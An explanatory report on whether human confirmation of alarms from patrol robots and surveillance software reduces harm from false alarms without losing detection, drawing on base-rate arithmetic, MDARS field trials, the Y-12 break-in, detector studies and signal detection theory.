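# Human confirmation of alarms in autonomous security systems: does a second stage reduce harm from false alarms without losing detection?

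## What is a two-stage security system, and why add a person?

A two-stage security system pairs a machine that raises alarms with a person who checks each alarm before anyone acts on it. The machine may be a patrol robot, a drone or software that monitors footage from a fixed camera. The person works in a control room, which may be on site or in another state. Offices, data centres, building sites and nuclear facilities use versions of this system. They usually include a person because the machines raise far more alarms than there are intruders.

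For example, a robot patrolling a warehouse at three in the morning might use its infrared sensor to detect something warm and about as tall as a person between two racks. The software scores the shape above its alarm threshold and sends a short clip to the control room, where an operator watches it. The shape could be a burglar or a cleaner who stayed late. If the operator sees a burglar or can't tell, she sends a guard. If she recognises the cleaner, she closes the alarm and the robot continues its patrol.

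The robot's software is the detector. The operator's check of an alarm is confirmation, which security engineers call assessment. A dismissal is her decision that the alarm is false, so nobody responds. Dispatch means sending guards or police.

The US Army and Navy tried such a system in 1998 in a working warehouse at Anniston Army Depot in Alabama. *Early User Appraisal of the MDARS Interior Robot*, by Laird, Everett and colleagues, describes a robot that patrolled by itself and needed a guard at a console only when it met an "exceptional condition" such as a security breach. After several months of reliable service, the robot began to report intruders "with a high degree of certainty" where there were none. The engineers eventually found that dust from worn electrical brushes was shorting a circuit under the spinning sensors. The high certainty score didn't prevent false alarms because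 the software was working from a bad signal, but a guard looking at the robot's video could see that the aisle was empty.

### Why most alarms are false

Two numbers describe an intrusion sensor, according to Russell (2025), in *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm*, a test plan from Sandia National Laboratories, which researches security for US nuclear sites. One is how reliably the sensor picks up intruders, and the other is how often it alarms without one. Here are invented counts for a patrol robot over some months:

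| | Real threats | Harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| Robot raises an alarm | 9 | 100 |
| Robot raises no alarm | 1 | 9,900 |
| Total | 10 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all events that are real threats: 10 in 10,010, or about 0.1%. Recall is the share of real threats that the detector passes on, 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it passes on as threats, 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Most people would call that a good detector. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is nonetheless poor:

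9 real alarms ÷ (9 real alarms + 100 false alarms) ≈ 8%

The detector raises a false alarm on only one harmless event in a hundred, but there are a thousand harmless events for every threat, so it raises about ten false alarms per threat. People who hear "90% recall, 1% false positives" tend to expect that an alarm is probably real, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides on computer security, gives an example in which attacks are more common. If 1% of network traffic is an attack and the detector is right 90% of the time on both attacks and harmless traffic, about 92% of its alarms are false.

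Better recall would barely raise precision, which would reach only 9% even if the robot caught all ten threats. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would raise it to 47%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's usefulness for computer networks. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he added that the necessary rate may sometimes be out of reach. His reasoning uses only counts, so it also applies to warehouses.

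It is hard to apply to a camera on wheels, though, because the false-positive rate depends on what counts as one harmless event. A moth that crosses the lens for ten seconds could be one event or three hundred video frames. Security engineers avoid this problem by counting false alarms per day. US nuclear regulatory guidance, which Russell cites, sets a design goal of no more than one "false" and one "nuisance" alarm per zone per day. In training notes from Sandia National Laboratories (2015), an alarm is a nuisance if the assessment camera shows a rabbit, and false if its source is unknown. Both are false alarms in ordinary speech, and a guard has to walk just as far to check either. A perimeter of 20 zones that only just met the goal would produce 40 of them a day, or 14,600 a year, even if no intruder ever came.

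### Why a person, and not a stricter detector

An alternative to adding a person is to raise the alarm threshold so that the robot reports only the clearest cases. This prevents many false alarms but may also suppress an occasional true one. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues, 2018) describes this tradeoff for faults inside robots, but it applies equally to detecting intruders. Thresholds that adjust themselves may also suppress true alarms.

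The alternative to adding a person is better sensing, which engineers have long pursued. In *Intelligent Security Assessment for a Mobile Robot*, Smurlo and Everett (1992) combined 82 sensors of five types into a single threat score, which rose when different sensors agreed or when something moved steadily across the field of view. They reported 99% detection and no nuisance alarms on one prototype. Six years later, Everett was on the Anniston team when a different robot began reporting intruders because of brush dust. Good results on a prototype are weak evidence of how a system will perform over months in a building with forklifts and bad wiring.

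A person brings information that the detector lacks. She may know that the night shift changes at two, or that a contractor is due. Besides filtering out false alarms, she can tell guards about the intruders. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear licensees to judge whether each alarm is genuine because sensors "can incorrectly alarm". NRC's *Assessment* adds that this check gives guards the number, location and weapons of the intruders. Guards are better prepared if they know that two men with bolt cutters are by the east door, rather than only that zone 14 has tripped.

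Observer's *Why Robots Observe, But Humans Still Decide* (2026), an opinion-style article, argues instead that a person must decide because the language models behind many modern systems have no grounded understanding of the physical world. That may be true, but the argument weakens as models improve. The base-rate argument is stronger, because most of a very good detector's alarms will still be false if threats are rare enough.

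### Counting false alarms and counting harm

If an operator spends twenty seconds on each false alarm, a hundred of them take about half an hour. A single false alarm can do much more harm if it brings armed officers to the wrong person. A system can therefore reduce either the number of false alarms or the harm they do without reducing the other.

False alarms vary in the harm they cause. In a mild case, described in Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a home camera alert wrongly reported to a woman in Houston that her neighbour's house was on fire. She hurried out of her office, played the video and saw a car's brake lights, so the harm was limited to a fright and an interrupted morning. It is more serious when someone is stopped without cause. An employee who is at the office before dawn may have to explain himself to a voice from a robot's screen or, worse,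 to a guard who is holding his arm. More serious still are cases with drawn guns and handcuffs, as at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County in 2025, where police handcuffed a student after software mistook a bag of crisps for a firearm, although reviewers had already dismissed the alarm.

Frequent nuisance alarms gradually lower the chance of detection through the "cry wolf" effect, according to the Sandia training notes, because guards who keep finding animals stop expecting intruders. In July 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee and reached the building that holds most of the US stockpile of highly enriched uranium. The alarms worked, but *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the watchdog group POGO, reports that guards ignored them because false alarms were routine and the cameras covering the area were broken,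 and that 20 minutes passed before a single guard came to look. The local news site Oak Ridge Today, drawing on the official inquiry, reported that one guard silenced an alarm without looking out of his viewing port. Others heard the intruders hammering and took them for maintenance workers, who often turned up unannounced in the dark. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found "troubling displays of ineptitude in responding to alarms".

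The Y-12 break-in shows the harm of both false alarms and missed ones, because years of false alarms contributed to a real one being missed. The intruders there were protesters who wanted to make a point about nuclear weapons. Other intruders steal, set fires or hurt people working late, and a missed alarm leaves them free to finish.

Detecting an intruder too late can be as bad as not detecting one at all. According to slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2024), guards must be able to arrive before the intruder gets past the remaining walls, doors and distance. This time is measured from detection, and the slides include the rule "no assessment = no detection", meaning that a tripped sensor doesn't count as a detection until someone has judged the alarm. The operator's decision time therefore reduces the time left for the guards to arrive. If the barriers hold for four minutes after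 the sensor trips and the guards need three to arrive, the operator has one minute to decide, including any time she spends on an earlier alarm.

### Three questions about confirmation

To judge whether a human check works, we need to know whether it removes false alarms, whether it reduces the harm they do, and whether it preserves recall, so that real threats still get a response.

Suppose the operator in the table's warehouse dismisses 90 of the 100 false alarms and, by mistake, one of the nine real ones. Guards now go out 18 times instead of 109, a large improvement on the first question. The result on the third question is worse, because guards respond to eight of the ten threats instead of nine. The operator can't catch a threat that the robot didn't report, so the recall of the whole system is the detector's recall multiplied by the operator's recall on the alarms that reach her.

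These counts are not enough to answer the second question. The ten false alarms that the operator passes on are likely to be the convincing ones, such as a man who really does look as if he is forcing a door, and the guards arrive believing that a colleague has confirmed an intruder. If that belief leads them to use more force, harm could fall by much less than nine tenths. It could also fall by more if the operator tells them what she is unsure of.

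The operator's effect on recall also depends on how guards would respond without one. In theory, they would be sent to nine of the ten threats. But that assumes they respond to the 109th alarm as they did to the first, and Y-12 is a reason to doubt it. An operator who dismisses one in nine real threats might still leave a site better protected than guards who no longer trust the robot's alarms. Finding out requires measuring both arrangements.

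### Where the evidence comes from

Few researchers have measured this on patrol robots, and the existing studies mostly test the robot alone. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reports a patrol robot that judged 114 of 125 trials correctly and responded with simulated phone calls and sirens, without an operator confirming the alarms. The paper labels the resulting 91.2% "precision", but it is accuracy, the share of all trials judged correctly. If that robot erred equally often on threats and on harmless scenes, and one scene in a thousand were a threat, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false.

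Theoretical work includes a person but has to assume how that person behaves. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) models an operator who looks at evidence from a drone and may decide wrongly. A statistical test accumulates the operator's decisions until the answer is accurate enough. Other research has robots check one another. *Collective Anomaly Perception During Multi-Robot Patrol* (2023) assumes that anomalies found on patrol are "quite likely to be false positives" and looks for agreement among several robots before a user commits scarce guards.

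Field accounts have different gaps. Laird and colleagues explain the brush-dust fault well but don't report how many times guards went out because of it, and they mention that some guards refused to run the system at all. Success stories also need careful reading. In May 2026, security robots helped Atlanta police identify a suspect in a car break-in at 3:40 a.m., but according to WSB-TV's *Robot security helps catch break-in suspect at Atlanta apartments*, human pilots steered the robots and staff watching the cameras had spotted the suspect, so there was no autonomous alarm for a person to confirm.

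Recall is the hardest thing to measure in ordinary operations. When a guard is sent to a false alarm and finds a cleaner, the mistake is obvious. When a real alarm is wrongly dismissed, nobody goes to check, and the theft may be discovered weeks later or never. Recall can be measured with seeded tests, which are staged threats inserted into normal work, but many are needed. By the calculation in Sandia's training notes, detecting 30 out of 30 staged intruders shows only that a sensor's detection rate is at least 90%, at 95% confidence.

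For these reasons, much of the usable evidence comes from other security work in which a machine flags something rare and a person judges it: baggage screening, face recognition, gun detection, gunshot sensors, licence-plate readers and burglar alarms. Experimenters know the right answer when they plant a knife in an X-ray image, and police can record what officers found when they arrived. These tasks only partly resemble patrol. An airport screener can hold a bag back and search it, whereas a person in a warehouse aisle may walk out of shot. An officer can compare a plate with the number on the wanted list, but a warehouse operator has to work out whether a man in a dark jacket is allowed to be there, and the clip may not show enough to tell.

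## How does an alarm travel from a patrol robot to the control room and on to a response?

An operator can judge only the alarms that reach her, using the pictures and data that come with them. By then the robot has already determined where to look, whether something moved and whether it was a person. After the operator judges the alarm, someone has to decide whom to send and be able to call them back. Designers arrange these steps differently, and the arrangement limits how much a human check can achieve.

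The fullest public descriptions of the alarm process come from the Mobile Detection Assessment and Response System (MDARS), the US Army and Navy programme that put a robot in the Anniston warehouse. In the late 1990s, the programme also developed a four-wheeled diesel robot for storage yards and fuel depots. Companies that sell patrol robots today describe their systems mostly in marketing pages, which give the order of the steps but few measurements.

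### From a warm shape to an alarm

The outdoor MDARS robot looked for intruders only while it stood still, according to Cory, Everett and Pastore in *Radar-Based Intruder Detection for a Robotic Security System*. It stopped at random points on its patrol, and a turret turned an infrared camera to scan the surroundings one sector at a time. When something moved, the software opened a track file recording the target's direction, its shape in pixels and how long it persisted. The turret then centred on the most persistent target so that a radar beside the camera could measure its distance and speed.

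The software used the distance to work out the target's real size, because a cat nearby can fill as many pixels as a man far away. It then compared that size with 32 square feet (about 3 square metres), the extreme case of a person with arms and legs spread, and classified the target as human or non-human.

Cory and colleagues claim that this combination detected more than 99% of intruders with a false-alarm rate below 1%. They don't say what the 1% is a percentage of, so it is hard to compare with the programme's limit of one nuisance or false alarm per robot per shift. If it means 1% of looks, a robot that took 300 looks in a shift could raise three false alarms. The detection figure leaves out intruders who crossed the yard while the robot was driving to its next stop, so the patrol as a whole would have caught a smaller share.

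### Automatic checks before the operator

The radar checked the infrared camera's detections before the system reported a target to the control room. Current systems often do this check in software. An automatic check saves operators time, but they never see the events it discards.

One common check is to wait for more video frames. A patch of cloud or steam may look like smoke in one frame and not in the next, but a real fire persists. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, Dumitru and Spînu (2026) required a possible fire to have a high enough score, a plausible size and the right colour, and to last for several consecutive frames. On 49 test clips, the detector alone alarmed on all 24 that showed fire or smoke and on 13 of the 25 harmless ones. With the checks, it alarmed on 23 of the fire or smoke clips and one of the harmless ones.

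The filters did much worse on still images, which have no next frame. False alarms fell from 19.4% to 8.9% of harmless images, but detection fell from 89.7% to 53.6%. The colour filter alone accounted for 54% of the real cases discarded.

The first result is more relevant to a patrol robot because the robot films video, but intruders are harder to confirm this way than fires. An intruder may cross the picture in two seconds or repeatedly disappear behind racks. The software also links detections between frames by how much their positions overlap, and a moving robot shifts everything in view, which can reduce that overlap.

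A system can grade alarms instead of only passing or discarding them. *MULTICAST* (Olmos, Pérez-Hernández et al., 2021) does this for handguns in surveillance video. When a first neural network finds a possible gun, the alarm level is "low". A second network then examines that part of the picture. If it also detects a gun in one frame, the level rises to "elevated", which calls for human verification. If it does so in five consecutive frames, the level rises to "high", which calls for immediate attention. A third network predicts where the gun will appear next, so the system can check there if the first network loses it.

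The test used ten short clips filmed for the purpose with home security cameras, five with a gun and five without. The first network alone raised an alarm on all five gun clips and four of the harmless ones. The full system, which raised an alarm only at "high", caught four of the five guns and raised no false alarms. Five harmless clips are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a system that alarmed wrongly on 45% of harmless scenes would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on five clips. In footage of an actual jewellery robbery, the system found the gun in only 26 of the 135 places where one was visible.

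The ten-clip test had no operator. An operator who reviewed "elevated" alarms as well as "high" ones might have caught the missed gun, but she would also have had to check more false alarms. Skipping her check of "high" alarms would be unsafe, because brush dust made the Anniston robot report intruders with high certainty.

Another robot can provide a second look. *Collective Anomaly Perception During Multi-Robot Patrol* simulated eight robots in a building with 40 checkpoints, one of which held a real anomaly. When two robots met, they exchanged records. If one had marked a checkpoint suspicious and the other had marked it clear, both changed their entry to "uncertain". With a 5% chance of a sensor error at each visit, the robots agreed on about six false anomalies in an hour under the worst patrol pattern and far fewer than one under the best. Robots that met more often agreed sooner, but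 they also spread each other's errors.

The simulation generated errors independently at each visit, so a second visit would usually correct an error from the first. Real errors can repeat, because a hot pipe may look like a person on every infrared camera that passes it. Repeat visits also work better for a stationary target, such as a hidden listening device, than for an intruder who keeps moving.

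A vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, can check what is happening in a scene. Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *VESSI*, gave four such models one frame per second of crime footage and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the frame showed fighting. Frames with a sufficiently confident "yes" went to a person for review. To measure the errors, they labelled 5,909 frames from 65 crime videos by hand and counted every "yes":

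| Model | Flagged, of frames showing the crime | Flagged, of other frames |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25.4% | 6.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 94.7% | 82.0% |

The models that detected more crime also flagged more footage that showed no crime. A model can miss some frames of a crime and still catch it, because one flagged frame can bring a person to the video. But Qwen2.5-VL, the most selective model, flagged no frames in about a third of the full set of 950 crime videos.

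On 50 ordinary videos, which look more like a quiet night on patrol, Qwen2.5-VL flagged only about 0.07% of frames. At one frame per second, that would still be about 60 frames per camera per day for each type of crime, and the test covered 13 types. Many of those frames might show the same scene, so the number of separate alarms could be much lower. The models tested were small and released between 2023 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

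Detection also depends on how the software handles doubt. Cavasin and colleagues treated an answer of "uncertain" as no alert. With one wording of the question, LLaVA-1.5 answered "uncertain" for 80% of the frames and flagged only 17% of the frames that showed the crime. A person might have resolved some of the uncertain cases, but the software never passed them on.

Vision-language models can also be slow. The patrol robot in *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* took between 2.5 and 25.2 seconds to turn an image into an alert, and 84% of its responses came within 14 seconds. A person could walk the length of its 14-metre test corridor in about ten seconds. The hazards in the test were large, stationary printed pictures that filled much of the camera's view.

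### What reaches the control room

Laird and colleagues describe how a control computer regularly requested each MDARS warehouse robot's status and found any alarm in the reply, rather than waiting for the robot to send one. If a robot didn't reply after several tries, the computer marked it as non-responsive. This method, called polling, adds a short delay, but it can also reveal that a robot has lost its radio link or that someone has disabled it. Without such a check, that robot would look the same as one with no alarms to report.

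When the outdoor robot detected an intruder, a synthesised voice in the control room announced the alarm's certainty as a percentage, along with the intruder's distance and direction. The screen showed the robot in red on a map, with a line pointing towards the intruder and live video alongside.

A recorded clip shows the operator what set off the alarm, and live video lets her follow what happens next. With only live video, she may see an empty yard and dismiss a real threat because the intruder has already moved behind a building.

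She also has to know where the robot is. During training at Anniston, guards told the engineers they didn't know the exact location of the warehouse on the screen's map, so the engineers added the surrounding buildings and a north arrow.

When several alarms arrive together, the operator needs a queue. The MDARS software ranked events by priorities set for each site and assigned them to operator stations automatically. *Command and Control for Mixed Manned and Unmanned Security Forces* (Carroll, Gilbreath and colleagues) describes a 2003 version designed to let one guard oversee up to 255 robots and sensors. That limit was theoretical, since computing power and radio capacity ran out sooner. The software could show video from four robots at once.

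The queue also included robot faults. At Anniston, a crack in the concrete could jolt the robot's safety bumper and trigger an emergency stop. The software then assigned the robot to an operator station until a guard pressed "Resume". An operator dealing with a stopped robot can't assess a possible intruder at the same time, so robot faults reduce the time available for confirmation even when they produce no false alarms.

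A single intruder can also fill the queue by setting off one alarm after another. Dumitru and Spînu's system suppresses repeat alarms for a set time if the camera, event type and subject all match. Two unknown people still produce two alarms if the software can tell them apart. If it can't, it may suppress the second person's alarm as a repeat of the first.

*MIDAS, the Mobile Intrusion Detection and Assessment System* describes a surveillance unit from 1990 that kept tracking an intruder without raising new alarms once the operator had assessed him. The operator's camera was separate from the rotating detector, so the system could still find other intruders while she examined a possible diversion. The outdoor MDARS robot, however, carried its infrared camera and radar on a single turret that followed the intruder after an alarm, so one intruder might have served as a decoy for another.

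### What the operator can do

The MDARS operator could take over the camera with a joystick, listen through the robot's microphone and speak to the person on screen. Video often can't show whether someone has permission to be there, but an operator can ask for a name and check it against a list. A burglar who hears the operator will know he has been seen, and may flee or hide before the guards arrive.

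By 2003, the operator could mark an intruder on the map as "acknowledged", "rejected" or "authorized". Unlike a single dismiss button, the last two labels separate false detections, such as a flapping tarpaulin, from correct detections of people with a right to be there, such as night-shift workers. Site managers may be able to prevent alarms about authorized people by updating a staff list, without changing the detector.

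Cobalt AI, which sells indoor security robots, employs its own specialists as operators to verify events and decide how to escalate them, according to *Cobalt Security Robot*. An earlier company article, *Human-in-the-Loop Robotics Demonstrates the Power of Partnership*, gives the example of an operator distinguishing an intruder from an employee working late before anyone alerts the police. If the threat is real, the operator briefs the first responders. The company claims "superior results" for this arrangement but gives no figures for false alarms removed or intruders missed.

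Asylon, a security company that uses Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robot, also sends robots to check other systems' alarms. When a fence sensor or weapon-detecting camera raises an alarm, Spot can follow a programmed response, or a remote operator can steer it to the scene. Hodgens, who works for Asylon, argues on Boston Dynamics' website that this keeps guards away from danger. He reports more than 100,000 completed missions, which shows that customers use the service but not how often its operators judge alarms correctly.

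A patrol project at Carnegie Mellon University handles alarms similarly with a Knightscope robot. In the use case in its *System Summary*, the software flags a person who is lying down, loitering or trespassing. It sends the robot to the spot and switches the officer's screen to live video when the robot arrives. The officer then confirms the emergency or dismisses it, for instance because the people are playing frisbee.

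The robot would need more than two minutes to travel 200 metres at 1.5 metres per second, the speed at which the project tests its steering. A trespasser could be gone by then. If the alarm came from a fixed camera, showing the officer the camera's clip immediately would let her start assessing the alarm while the robot was still on its way.

Carnegie Mellon University's *System Requirements* lists the ability to "confirm or dismiss" alarms as a system function, but its mandatory performance targets cover mapping, navigation and the user's connection to the robot. For example, the software must notify the operator within 50 milliseconds if the robot's system shuts down. The document sets no target for how quickly or accurately the operator can judge an alarm. A system could therefore meet every mandatory target without anyone testing the human check, though it may be sensible to get the robot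 driving reliably first.

### Does the robot wait or act?

Designs also differ in what the robot does before a person has judged the alarm:

| System | Who judges the alarm | What the robot does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor MDARS robot | A guard at the control console | Keeps its camera on the intruder |
| Cobalt | The company's security specialists | Lets them speak to people nearby |
| Asylon with Spot | Remote operators or on-site staff | Goes to the source of another system's alarm |
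| Carnegie Mellon University project | A security officer | Drives to the flagged place and streams video |
| *Embodied Hazard Mitigation* robot | Nobody before the first response | Sounds a siren or sends alerts |

The robot in the last row searched its model's description of the scene for words such as "firearm" and matched them to fixed responses. A false siren is mostly an annoyance, and if the threat is real, the siren might scare off a thief while the operator is still looking. An automatic call to the police would be far riskier, because armed officers could be on their way before anyone noticed that the system had mistaken a cordless drill for a firearm.

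The MDARS engineers had already connected "less-than-lethal" munitions to the control system, and they expected later robots to carry both lethal and less-than-lethal weapons. If an operator wrongly confirmed an alarm, an armed robot could injure someone before a guard arrived and noticed the mistake.

### Who may confirm an alarm

The operator may be a guard on the site or an employee of the robot company in another city. A local guard is more likely to recognise a cleaner, while a remote specialist may have more practice with the robot. Guards at Anniston, for example, received about two hours of training, which Laird and colleagues themselves considered inadequate. Twice, a guard halted a robot while it was charging, for reasons nobody could explain, and the robot could not return to patrol without help.

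Most of these designs rely on one person's verdict, but the EU AI Act requires more for remote biometric identification, which means identifying someone from a distance, for example by comparing a face on video with a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

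The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether people are who they claim to be, such as a face scanner at an office door. It also exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

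Article 14(5) would not cover a patrol robot that detects only "a person", but it would probably cover one that compares faces with a list of banned visitors. The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who has seen the first reviewer's answer may simply agree with it.

### If nobody answers

An operator may be busy, asleep or away from her desk when an alarm arrives. In 2014 the MDARS project manager told ExecutiveGov that after an alert the operator "can come back to the control station and decide what action to take". This works only if she returns in time, but neither Cory and colleagues nor Carnegie Mellon University sets a time limit for her response or describes what the system does if she never responds.

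An unanswered alarm can close automatically, trigger a dispatch or pass to someone else. The warehouse robot in the earlier example raised 109 alarms, nine of them real. If the operator fails to answer one alarm in ten, about ten false alarms and one real one go unanswered. Closing them all automatically would miss the real threat, while sending guards to all of them would add about ten wasted trips.

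Passing the alarm to a second operator can avoid both problems if there is enough time. If the guards can wait one minute for a decision, the first operator might have 30 seconds to answer before the alarm goes to a colleague. If neither answers, sending an unarmed guard to look is a reasonable default. Automatically calling armed police is harder to justify, because nobody has yet seen evidence of a threat.

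### Dispatch, cancellation and the log

After confirming an alarm, the MDARS dispatcher could send a nearby patrol team, follow its vehicle on the same map as the robots, and watch video from its dashboard. Carroll and colleagues wanted the team to receive the robot's live data on the way so that the guards could see the evidence themselves. When the team arrived, the dispatcher could give it control of the robot. One military policeman compared the robot to a police dog, which the team could post at an entrance or send ahead into an unexplored area.

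Live data also gives the guards a chance to notice a mistake. If they can see a man pushing a cleaning trolley, they may slow down and ask him who he is.

If the operator discovers the mistake first, she needs to cancel the alarm. In the Carnegie Mellon University scenario, a confirmed alarm goes to both the police and an operations centre while the robot stays at the scene. An officer who then recognised the "trespasser" would have to notify both, but the scenario includes no step for this. As the Kenwood High School case shows, a cancellation has to reach the people actually on their way, and the operator needs them to acknowledge it.

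The log should preserve each of these steps. Dumitru and Spînu keep a record of all detections as well as a shorter list of alarms that need attention. After a theft, investigators can use such a record to check whether the system detected the thief but a later filter held back the alarm.

The log needs to record the operator's verdict just as carefully. In the Carnegie Mellon University interface, the officer clicks "Dismiss" to send the robot back on patrol, even after confirming an emergency. If the log kept only that click, real threats would look like false alarms, and engineers who used those labels to retrain the detector would train it to ignore such threats. A useful entry would record the officer's verdict separately from the robot's return to patrol, along with the clip she saw, how long she took to decide and what the guards found.

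## What does a second stage do to false alarms and recall in theory?

A real threat gets a response only if the robot flags it and the operator then confirms it, so the recalls of the two stages multiply:

system recall = detector's recall × operator's recall on flagged threats

False alarms follow the same rule:

system false-positive rate = detector's false-positive rate × share of false alarms that the operator confirms

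An operator who checks a detector's alarms can't raise recall above the detector's own, because she never sees the threats it missed. She reduces false alarms, but she also reduces recall if she dismisses any real threats. A second stage therefore makes sense only if it reduces false alarms far more than recall.

Suppose a robot encounters 10,000 events, 10 of which are real threats. Its recall is 95% and its false-positive rate is 2%. The operator confirms 90% of the real threats she sees and 5% of the false alarms. The fractions below are averages over many such periods:

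| | Real threats | False alarms | Total | Precision | System recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms from the robot | 9.5 | 199.8 | 209.3 | 4.5% | 95% |
| Alarms the operator confirms | 8.55 | 10.0 | 18.5 | 46% | 85.5% |

Guards go out about 19 times instead of 209, and nearly half of those trips lead to a real threat. But the second stage also dismisses a tenth of the threats that the robot had caught.

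The operator's precision depends on the robot's filtering. If she watched all 10,000 events herself with the same error rates, she would confirm nine threats and about 500 false alarms, a precision of under 2%. Filtering raises the proportion of threats from one in a thousand events to about one in 22 alarms, so her 5% error rate produces far fewer false alarms for each threat she confirms.

*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) works through a similar imaginary case with two cargo scanners. The first scanner flags 590 of 10,100 items, including 90 of the 100 that contain explosives. A more complex and expensive scanner then checks those 590 and flags 108, including 88 of the 90. Precision rises from 15% to 81%, while recall falls only from 90% to 88%. The loss is small because the second scanner detects 98% of the explosives that reach it. An operator who detected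 90% of them would miss more than four times as many.

### The same product in physical protection

Engineers who design security for nuclear sites use the same multiplication. In Bishop (2008), *Introduction to Interior and Exterior Sensors*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, the formula is:

P<sub>D</sub> = P<sub>S</sub> × P<sub>A</sub>

P<sub>D</sub> is the probability of detection, P<sub>S</sub> is the probability that a sensor responds to the intruder, and P<sub>A</sub> is the probability of assessment, which is the operator's part. At Y-12 the alarms worked but the cameras covering the area were broken, so P<sub>S</sub> was high, P<sub>A</sub> was low, and a better sensor would not have helped.

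The formula has no term for false alarms. A guard who confirmed every alarm would have a perfect P<sub>A</sub> but remove no false alarms, so a site needs to measure false alarms separately.

Stopping an intruder requires a timely response as well as detection. *EASI Model*, an appendix to a textbook on physical protection, therefore multiplies the probability of detection by the probability that the alarm message reaches the response force and the probability that the force has enough time to act. If the robot and operator together detect 85.5% of intruders, 95% of messages get through and guards arrive in time in 80% of those cases, the guards interrupt about 65% of intruders.

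### Threats the operator never sees

The robot in the example misses one threat in twenty, which limits system recall to 95%. Better training, a larger screen or a second reviewer can't recover those threats.

A person who also watches the unflagged scenes could catch some of the threats the system misses. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes such a person, who requires less evidence after an alarm than when there is no alarm, because a threat is more likely after an alarm. An operator who sees only flagged clips can apply only the first standard.

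Showing her the unflagged clips as well would catch very few additional threats. The robot leaves about 9,790 events unflagged, which contain half a threat on average, so she would have to watch nearly 20,000 clips for each missed threat. At her 5% error rate, she would also send guards to almost a thousand harmless events among those clips. Reviewing a sample of unflagged clips may still help the site estimate what the robot misses.

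The usual remedy is to loosen the robot's threshold. Suppose this increases its recall to 99% and its false-positive rate to 6%. The robot then raises about 609 alarms, and the operator confirms 8.9 real threats and 30 false alarms. System recall improves by less than four percentage points, to 89.1%, but the operator has nearly three times as many alarms to review. Even if the robot flagged every threat, system recall would be 90%, because the operator would still dismiss a tenth of them.

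### Making the operator more cautious

The operator would have to confirm 96% of the real threats she sees to bring system recall back to 95% with the loosened robot. She can do this without becoming more skilled by dismissing fewer doubtful clips, but she will then confirm more false alarms.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made from uncertain evidence, separates an observer's skill from her criterion. Skill, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well she can tell threats from harmless scenes. The criterion is how suspicious a scene must look before she confirms the alarm. In the simplest version, her impressions of threats and of harmless scenes follow two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations.

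The operator in the example has a d′ of about 2.9. If she lowers her criterion until she confirms 96% of real threats, she will also confirm about 12% of false alarms. With the loosened robot, that gives:

| | Alarms to review | Dispatches | System recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot, no operator | None | 209 | 95% |
| Original robot, original operator | 209 | 19 | 85.5% |
| Loosened robot, original operator | 609 | 39 | 89.1% |
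| Loosened robot, cautious operator | 609 | 81 | 95% |

In theory, a site can cut dispatches by about 60% and keep all of the original robot's recall if it accepts a lower precision, about 12%, and many more reviews. The calculation assumes that reviewing 609 alarms doesn't make the operator tired or careless, and we can't test that assumption with the bell curves.

Health programmes arrange tests in a similar order. According to *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for neglected tropical diseases, HIV programmes typically start with a test that misses very few infections, then give a more specific test only to people with a positive result. An operator can serve as the more specific test in a security system, but she has less time than a laboratory because an intruder can keep moving while she checks the alarm.

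### Choosing the robot's threshold for the pair

Loosening the robot becomes worthwhile only as the target recall approaches the original robot's limit of 95%. If a site can accept a recall of 90%, an operator with the same skill could reach it with either robot by adjusting her criterion, but she would send guards to about 19 false alarms with the original robot and about 33 with the loosened one.

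Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this problem for factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms. In their model, an automatic monitor and a person watch noisy signals that partly overlap. When the monitor raises an alarm, the person examines the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. Sorkin and Woods found that the usual design practice, setting the monitor for its own best balance of detections and false alarms, does not give the best performance for the pair. They also found that the pair's performance depends heavily on how the person responds to the alarm.

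They recommended considering the operator's workload when setting the threshold, because the best threshold for an operator with plenty of time can be the worst for a busy one. Suppose the operator has time for only 300 alarms in the period, and the software closes the rest automatically. With the loosened threshold, she sees fewer than half of the alarms, and system recall falls to about 47% even if she is cautious. With the original threshold, she can review all 209 alarms, and recall is about 91%.

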